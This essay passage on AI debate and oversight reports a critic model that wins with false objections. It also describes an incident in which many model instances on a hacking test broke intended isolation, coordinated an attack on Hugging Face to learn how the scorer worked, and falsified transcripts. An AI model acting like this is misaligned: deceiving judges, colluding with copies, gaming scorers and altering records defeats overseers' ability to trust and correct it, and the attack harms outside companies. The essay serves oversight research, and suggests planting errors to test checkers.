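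The lasting accuracy matters more than the 2 extra points, because an overseer who can't judge the solutions can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point. In these experiments, a weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Replies may therefore be useful in training even if they don't help a judge who only needs a verdict.

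In a similar but less encouraging experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that easier problems and a limit on how long the model could think explain the difference. Both experiments used mathematics, where researchers can look up who was right. False objections would be harder to notice in a debate about whether a patient needs an operation.

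### Instances that work together

Two contestants can also agree not to compete. Copies of the same model may not need to communicate to produce the same result, because if one copy tends to overlook or excuse a certain kind of flaw, the copy that is supposed to criticise it will too.

In July 2026, instances of OpenAI's models communicated even though the company had meant to keep them apart. They were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They divided up the work, and one instance handed out hundreds of assignments.

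An agreement among human contestants tends to break down because each can gain by working a little harder than the others. Some of these instances instead risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Instances that act like this could keep an agreement that people would break.

In this test, however, one instance's success took nothing away from another, and many of them faced the same obstacle, so they had good reason to help each other. In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the incident doesn't show that debaters would collude. It does show that an overseer can't assume instances are isolated just because she intended them to be. She can test a checker by planting errors in work done by a copy of it and in work done by an unrelated system. If the checker reports fewer of the errors in its copy's work, she shouldn't rely on it to check its copies, whether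 the cause is collusion or a shared blind spot.

She also needs records that the instances can't alter. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
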